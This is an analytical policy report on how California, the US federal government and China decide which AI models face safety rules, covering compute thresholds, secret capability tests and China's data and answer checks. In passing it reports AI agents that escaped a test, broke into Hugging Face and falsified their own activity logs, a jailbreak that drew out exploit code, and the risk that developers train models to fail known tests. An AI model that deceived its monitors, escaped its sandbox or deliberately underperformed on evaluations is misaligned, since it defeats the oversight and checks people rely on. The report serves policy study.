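The fourth category is harder to rule out. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The law expressly excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception. KQED concludes that this exclusion covers OpenAI's evaluation, but the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill. OpenAI could still argue that the deception did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The investigators published their findings in late August, after Snow testified, and the office has not publicly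 explained how it applied this category. A spokesperson later told Mission Local only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Neither official mentioned the models' compute. If the models had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the reporting rules would not have covered the incident, however serious it was. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, calls for a wider definition of critical safety incidents, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". "Large frontier developers" is the statutory term for companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds. The governor's office evidently thought the law already covered the companies and saw the definition of an incident, rather than compute, as the obstacle.

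The breach is therefore weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it first appears. SB 53 uses a process-based trigger to decide which models and developers it covers, and a trigger based on what a model has done to decide which incidents companies must report. The first trigger appears to have worked. The second appears to have failed because legislators set it so high that companies generally didn't have to report an incident unless someone was hurt. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that none of the frontier companies had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. A broader definition of a reportable incident could have covered the breach without changing the 10^26 threshold.

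SB 53 covers developers from the start of a large training run, so early coverage was not the obstacle either. It may be in the EU, where lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to models still in testing. SB 53 also provides for large developers to send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. But these summaries cover risks a company has foreseen, and the state would have learned promptly of the agents' escape only through an incident report.

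The compute threshold could still matter in a future case. The reporting duty applies to incidents involving frontier models, and a large developer may also make models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If one of those models escaped from a test, a broader definition of an incident would not require the developer to report it unless the state also changed its definition of a frontier model.

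Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, although the bill used the same 10^26 threshold. It counted a model acting autonomously without a user's request as a safety incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had died. The state and OpenAI might still have disagreed over whether the risk had increased. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argues that the bill's audits and extra safety duties could also have helped to prevent such incidents.

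Because there was no duty to report the breach, the public learned about it from the two companies and from investigators whose work OpenAI had limited. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover several later disclosures either, including incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained access to outside organisations' systems. The public might not have learned more under a stronger reporting rule, because a report to the Office of Emergency Services is not the same as public disclosure.

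### The November 2026 report

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

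Newsom's September order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. Besides the wider incident definition, the agency had to consider stationing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, having them check companies' safety documents, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. The order did not direct the agency to review the compute threshold.

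The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. None of the recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) replaces 10^26 operations with another threshold. The state would set baseline safety standards, whereas SB 53 lets companies write their own. Independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare verified plans for shutting models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

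Some of these proposals would still affect which models the law covers. The announcement describes the baseline standards as rules for "all AI companies". Taken literally, this means the standards would apply regardless of the compute threshold, even to developers of small models. But the announcement also refers to oversight of "powerful AI models", which a statute would have to define. Officials could use operation counts to choose which models to watch, but to decide when to use an emergency shutdown power, they would have to judge what a particular model is doing or might do.

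Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This cap would be process-based because it concerns how developers make a model, but it need not depend on the size of the training run. Regulators would have to find out how much of the work people still did, which they couldn't learn from an operation count.

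None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature from that month to carry out the recommendations. The independent checks will also take time to organise. Under Newsom's order, the agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria that verification organisations must meet.

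### The yearly review of 10^26

A separate process deals with the compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the three definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly report, so only they can change the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law but has not done so.

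The Department's aim is to keep the definition focused on models at the frontier of AI development. The law lists five things it must take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, adopting a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can know before training or deployment that the law will cover them
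- how simple it is to work out whether the law covers a person or model
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three favour compute over capability tests, because developers can estimate compute before training and outsiders can partly check it, while capability tests require a finished model. The list omits how well a measure reflects danger and how easily a developer could evade it, although the Department must consider recent evidence and scientific literature more generally. If the Department follows the list closely, it is more likely to recommend a different number, or a second condition alongside compute, than to abandon compute.

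The instruction to follow federal definitions could instead favor defining models by what they can do. President Trump's June 2026 executive order created the label "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified test of cyber abilities. A developer can't apply a secret test before training, and outsiders can't verify the result. But the California law calls for alignment with definitions in a federal "law or regulation", so the Department may not have to follow an executive order.

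The Department stopped accepting public comments for its first review on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, a schedule of reports to the legislature, lists no end date for the yearly reviews.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. New York's legislature first passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a test close to SB 1047's, which combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, including by adopting that law's $500 million revenue test. New York still requires reports within 72 hours of an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois's law, SB 315, also follows the California model. The three laws cover transparency,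 safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that if many states write their own definitions, developers will face a dozen sets of rules, and suggests that states follow common national and international standards. Shared standards would make compliance easier, but any mistake in the definition would affect every state that used it.

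The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's plan to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating the same matters.

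## The US government's move from a compute line to a secret capability test

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a federal compute threshold before any state had one. President Trump revoked that order and signed his own in June 2026. Under Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic espionage, uses a secret test of how well models can hack to decide which ones should get government review.

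### The 2023 order

The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. According to the Federal Register (2023), companies had to tell the Commerce Department about planned or ongoing training runs, how they protected a model's weights from theft, and the results of tests that tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until official testing guidance existed, they had to include any results they had on bioweapons, software exploits, influencing events and self-replication.

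These duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined by ability, roughly as large, general models that could do very well at tasks that threaten security or could easily be modified to do so. The Commerce Department was supposed to turn this definition into technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, the duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23. Like the EU's rules, the order used compute as a proxy for capability, but it gave developers no procedure for contesting the result.

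Anyone with a large enough computing cluster also had to report where it was and how powerful it was. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in a single data centre with fast connections between them. That is about 100,000 chips like DeepSeek's, counting 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in about a month:

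10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The government would therefore have known which sites could train a covered model quickly, but a company could still have split an undeclared run across several smaller sites.

The order also used 10^26 operations as a stand-in for hacking ability. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Until the department determined which models those were, a model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the size threshold. Less than three years later, the Trump administration set out to measure hacking ability directly.

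### The lower threshold for biological data

A biological sequence is a string of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or a protein. A model trained on millions of them can predict what a mutation will do or propose a protein that doesn't exist in nature. It doesn't have to be trained on law, history or programming, so it can be very good at biology with a small fraction of a chatbot's compute, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed every such model.

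The order gives no reason for choosing 10^23. At DeepSeek's chip speed and a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $164,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford. The biological threshold therefore applied to a very different group of developers than the 10^26 threshold did.

At least three models have passed it. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap, has 100 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

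6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

BioMap described the model in mid-2023, before Biden signed the order, and a US reporting duty could hardly have applied to a Chinese company anyway. In June 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, another protein model, which took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to train. In February 2025, after Trump had revoked the order, the nonprofit Arc Institute released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

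These totals are a poor guide to which model is most dangerous. Evo 2 took the most compute of the three, but the Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the model's training data to make misuse harder. Someone designing a pathogen might get more help from a model trained on those viruses, even if it took a fiftieth of the compute. That model would have been below 10^23 operations, so nobody would have had to report it.

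The word "primarily" in the order left another gap. If a company added a trillion tokens of protein sequences to 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the resulting model would be trained on as much biological data as xTrimoPGLM, but only the 10^26 threshold would apply because most of the data would be text. The lower threshold for biological sequence data would also have missed the drug-discovery tool MegaSyn, which works with chemical structures.

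A trigger could instead depend on what the biological data is about. Biosecurity researchers including Jassi Pannu and Doni Bloomfield have proposed controlling access to the small share of data that is most hazardous, such as measurements of how particular mutations change a virus's ability to spread. This would track the danger more closely than a count of operations, and most biologists could carry on as before. But someone would have to decide which data is hazardous, and controls do little about data that is already public. Biden's order had already commissioned a National Academies study of the risks from models trained on biological data, including data sets that the government hosts or pays for.

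### The end of the federal compute thresholds

In its last week in office, the Biden administration added another rule based on 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of the most powerful models to much of the world. It exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download, and any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a rival could use the open model instead. As open models improved, the exemption would have covered more powerful closed models, even with the compute threshold unchanged.

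Neither measure lasted. Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators. The Commerce Department dropped the export rule that May, two days before companies had to start complying. The government still had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to let federal testers examine their major new models before and after release. Because these agreements named the two companies, they needed no trigger to determine which developers were covered.

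### The June 2026 order

Attitudes in Washington changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking skills. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The order Trump signed on 2 June explicitly rules this out.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of scored test tasks, for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as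 appropriate".

In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies, which the government helps choose. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

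The two orders differ in almost every respect:

| | October 2023 order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Performance on a classified test of cyber ability |
| Who applies it | The developer, from its own training plans | The NSA director |
| When a developer can know | Before training | Once there is a model to test |
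| What follows | Mandatory reports | Voluntary government access and a staged release |
| Dangers examined | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence and self-replication | Cyberattacks |

The newer order is formally less strict than the older one because nobody has to submit a model. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The government can still act outside the voluntary framework, and it did so ten days after Trump signed the order.

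### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, sent Anthropic a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. The bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and used a legal power it had never before used to control access to a model, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records of the policy. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real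 time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The government has never published its evidence. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, relays reports that Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak and that the White House feared China could gain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

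Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

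Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the government may hold classified evidence that contradicts it. But if the account is right, the jailbreak exposed a gap in Fable 5's safeguards without showing that it gave attackers anything new. Removing a model does little for security when attackers can get the same help from several others.

The directive also did not depend on the new test, which the agencies had until 1 August to develop. It was prompted by a report that safeguards had failed, which a benchmark of the underlying model would not have measured. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would presumably have scored the same with their safeguards off, yet they posed very different risks to the public. A behaviour-based trigger therefore has to specify whether testers examine the bare model or the product that customers use. The EU has settled this for its own rules, under which good safeguards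 don't take a model out of the upper tier, but the US approach is not publicly known.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

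Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because the president had ruled out preclearance four weeks earlier.

Anthropic concluded that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion, by Anthropic's account of the evidence.

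### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations, all approved by the government, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

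The administration published no test results here either. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports its reasoning that a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments had the model. That argument would apply to almost any strong new model, so it doesn't show what was special about this one.

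The public evidence came from the developer, OpenAI. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol, the largest version, as the company's best model yet for cybersecurity. On a benchmark of exploit writing, Sol performed about as well as a preview version of Mythos while producing a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some parts of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of "Critical", a level of cyber danger that the company itself defines. It added that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

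OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it, arguing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from defenders too. The White House cleared a broad launch in early July after technical testing and talks with the company's executives, according to an Axios report cited by Holmberg (2026) in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The delay lasted about two weeks, and the testers' findings remain secret.

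The two interventions were therefore based on different kinds of evidence. The government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a specific finding that seems to have been minor. It restricted GPT-5.6 because the model was generally strong, which OpenAI's own results support, but there was no public finding of a particular danger. Officials did not point to a threshold that any of the models had crossed.

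Outsiders had also lost one way to check. On 10 June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told a federal evaluation body to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House then briefed a wider group of companies but declined to publish the text.

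Most of what outsiders know comes from people at those briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

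If this is accurate, the framework departs from a pure capability test, because it exempts open models however well they can hack. The exemption is convenient for open developers but hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a review before release would matter most for open models.

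"State-of-the-art" also makes the test relative, like the EU's "most advanced models", but the European Commission at least gives companies a number to go by.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages that month, which revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government also reached an agreement with the nonprofit but then declined to produce the key documents.

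Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government refused the request in a letter of 30 October, withholding all 30 records (60 pages) in full. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. They date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, to 17 September. Officials were evidently choosing who could use new models more than a month before the framework was finished.

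The government's main argument for refusing disclosure is that it could cause "grave damage to national security". It also argues that the lists of partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. Protect Democracy had argued in its brief that Trump's order classifies only the benchmark, and that officials had already shown the framework to private companies. By early November, no court was known to have ruled on the refusal.

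### The case for a secret test

A capability test measures the danger directly. A good one distinguishes a model that is very good at hacking from a harmless model of the same size, and it would also catch a small model whose developer had found a cheap way to teach it hacking. This precision matters because holding back a finished product is expensive and, for a company in a close race, not fully reversible. Heim and Koessler would use rough measures only for duties that are cheap and reversible.

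There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, although the order doesn't state any. If the NSA published them, a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping its other skills. Even an honest developer might end up with the answers in its training data, which would inflate the score. A realistic test may also use flaws in real software that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing those would help the attackers the policy is meant to stop. Spy agencies know a lot about such flaws, which is an argument for giving the job to the NSA.

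The Congressional Research Service notes that reviewing a model before release gives agencies time to look for ways it could be misused while there is still a chance to prevent that misuse. The government allowed all three models to be released within weeks, so the process hasn't worked as a ban so far.

These arguments for secrecy are strong for the tasks but much weaker for the rules around them. Exam boards keep their questions secret but publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure. Similarly, the NSA could keep its tasks secret while the government publishes which kinds of skill count, who decides, how long a review can take and how a developer can challenge the result. Publishing the threshold might tempt some developers to aim just below it, but that would be hard without seeing the tasks.

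### The case against it

The most practical objection is that developers have to build a model before they can find out whether it is covered. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

Secrecy also affects companies unequally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could shape the draft, while many smaller developers don't know whether the rules would cover them. Fortune (2026) reports that much of the industry doesn't know the thresholds, the covered models or the list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours the large companies that have read the text. The effect is probably modest for now, because developers with less advanced models seem likely to fall outside the framework, but it would grow if one of them caught up.

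The order also sets out no procedure for disputing a designation and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. In the EU, by contrast, a provider can see the Commission's file and respond before a final rejection. Companies in the US can still sue over particular actions under other laws, but a court case is too slow to help a developer whose product is off the market for 19 days. A firm called Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models a week later.

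Without published criteria, it's also hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The Department of Defense had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it warns that officials could secretly favour one company over a rival, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. The think tank wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

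This criticism doesn't come only from the president's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had in reality set up an involuntary approval system, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) had warned six days after the signing that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Most of these critics object to the missing procedure, and a compute threshold applied in secret with 90 minutes' notice would be open to the same complaint.

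The test is also too narrow, and publishing it wouldn't fix that. The order covers only cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not qualify, unless officials read "national security risks" in the unpublished framework more broadly than the order does. A review before release also can't stop a model from causing harm while it is still inside the company that built it. GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed its government review when OpenAI disclosed the model's part in the Hugging Face break-in.

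The 2023 order covered more kinds of danger, though crudely, and nothing in the June 2026 order replaces its threshold for specialised biological models.

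## China's checks on training data and on answers

China's main AI rules apply to services that could influence the public. A company that offers a chatbot to people in mainland China generally has to test the training data and the model's answers against published pass marks, then file the results with the authorities. This duty doesn't depend on training compute or on dangerous abilities such as hacking.

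### Which services must file

China's basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other central government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning that it could shape what people think or move them to act together.

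The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before offering a generative service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final text is narrower, but it doesn't define "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization", so officials have a lot of room to decide what counts as either.

This trigger depends on who can use a service and how it might influence them, so it is neither process-based nor behaviour-based. The EU similarly includes the number of users in its criteria for designating models below its compute threshold, but the Chinese trigger has no minimum number. It also has no exemption for small models. DeepSeek-V3 falls well below the EU's 10^25 threshold, but that wouldn't affect whether the Chinese trigger applied to a chatbot built on it.

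Suppose a company in Chengdu trains its own model for a travel chatbot that works in Chinese and English. As long as only its own staff use it, the company doesn't have to file, because the Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Once the chatbot is public, tourists will ask it about Tibetan monasteries and the history of Tiananmen Square, so the company could hardly argue that the service has no bearing on public opinion.

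TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, first set out what the company then has to test in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. It formed the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard, but officials use the standard to support the filing system, so a company that wants to file has good reason to follow it. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft it.

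The main numbers are the same in both texts. Their tests of data and answers apply only to companies the rules already cover, so the results affect only what a company has to fix.

### Checks on the training data

The first check applies to each source of data, which can be a website, a commercial supplier or an open data set. Before collecting from a source, the company takes a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the company can't collect from that source. It samples again after collection and must discard the source if the share is above 5%.

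The travel company might sample 2,000 posts from a popular forum and find that 130 of them, or 6.5%, break the rules. It then can't use any of the forum, including thousands of harmless posts about train tickets. The company can use a guidebook site where 3% of pages break the rules, but it must still filter everything it takes from the site before training.

"Illegal and unhealthy" covers pornography and incitement to terrorism, as well as content that harms the national image or undermines social stability. A foreign newspaper's archive could fail because of its reporting on Chinese politics, and its sports pages would then be excluded from training too. The 2024 document also banned any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat that ban, but it still requires companies that use foreign data to combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

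The next check covers the filtered data. People review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed problems. Software then uses keywords and classifiers to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must pass. The 2025 standard applies both tests separately to text, images, audio and video.

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure the overall share of bad data well. The pass mark allows this many bad items:

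4,000 × 4% = 160

If 5% of the data is bad, the sample will contain about 200 bad items, give or take 14, so it will almost certainly fail. If 3% is bad, the sample will contain about 120, give or take 11, and will almost certainly pass.

The same test is nearly useless for finding rare but dangerous data. Suppose one document in a million explains how to make a virus spread more easily. The chance that a sample of 4,000 includes such a document is about 0.4%, and a single bad item wouldn't affect the result anyway. The software check covers far more documents, but it also requires only that the data meet an average. A limit on the share of bad content suits harms that grow with volume, such as those from abusive text, but does little about data that is dangerous even in tiny amounts.

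The company must also show where its data came from. It needs contracts for data it bought and collection records for data it gathered itself, and it can't collect web pages whose owners have disallowed crawling. Checkers also examine another random sample of at least 4,000 items for personal information. The company must have the person's consent or another legal basis for using any they find. This requirement will be very hard to meet for text from the open web, where almost every news article names somebody.

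### Checks on the answers

To test the model's answers, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and updates it at least once a month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, put them to the model and read the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company must also use software to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% must pass.

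Testers examine what the model itself produces, before any filter removes or rewrites it. The travel company therefore can't pass by putting a strict filter on top of a badly trained model. A separate rule requires it to screen what users type in, but the model has to reach 90% without any filters. The US has not said publicly whether its testers also examine models without filters.

A model that refused to discuss anything sensitive would easily pass this test but be of little use. The company therefore needs two more question banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer, with at least 500 questions in each. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

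Many of the questions the travel chatbot should answer are about sensitive subjects. There must be at least 20 questions each on China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on gender, age, occupation and health. If someone asks about the Communist Party, the chatbot has to answer rather than change the subject, and its answer must not fall under any of the listed political risks.

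Suppose the chatbot gives acceptable answers to 930 of 1,000 questions from the main bank (93%) and refuses 288 of the 300 it should refuse (96%). Both results pass. But its training has made it too cautious about history, and it refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, above the limit of 15. The company trains it further on examples of acceptable answers and tests it again. This time it refuses 12 (4%).

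### From the test results to a filing number

The 2024 document describes the assessment report that goes with the filing. The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. For each requirement, the report records whether the service conforms, doesn't conform, or isn't covered, with evidence or an explanation. If the company does the assessment itself, three people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. One person can sign in two of these roles if the company explains the overlap. Because of the signatures, a regulator has named people to question if the results turn out to be false.

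A company can report that its service meets the requirements only "partially", as long as it explains the gaps and how it will close them, or shows that it reached the same level of safety in another way. It is not publicly known how many gaps officials accept in practice.

The travel company files through its local cyberspace office, and the Cyberspace Administration lists the service once the filing is complete. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in the product. If it had used another company's already filed model through an application programming interface (a connection that lets one program use another), it would have needed only a simpler registration with the local office.

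After filing, the company must still monitor the service, handle complaints and repeat the safety assessment whenever it makes an important update. Inspectors can ask it to explain its data sources, labelling rules and algorithms. If it breaks the Interim Measures, regulators can impose the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious.

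### What the tests measure

The standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of questions for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values", such as subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 |
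| Harm to other people's rights, such as health, privacy and reputation | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and three quarters of them are in the first two groups. The company can choose the topics of the other 870 or more.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated both texts, notes in its introduction to the TC260 document that bias, privacy and copyright are widely recognised concerns. CSET considers the rules for answering questions about China's political system and history specific to a tightly censored internet.

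None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability of the kind that worries the EU or the US. Testers don't measure whether a model can find a flaw in a browser, guide a novice through making a pathogen, or copy itself to another computer. A question about making nerve gas might fall under harm to people's health, but the model only has to refuse, and a refusal gets the same mark whether or not the model could have given correct instructions.

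These tests therefore measure a model's conduct, or how it usually answers, whereas a capability evaluation measures what it could do if someone worked hard to draw it out. The standard calls for questions that can provoke bad answers, but unlike the EU code, it doesn't require testers to try as hard as a realistic attacker would. A 90% pass rate on prepared questions wouldn't reveal the weakness to jailbreaks that US government tests found in DeepSeek's models.

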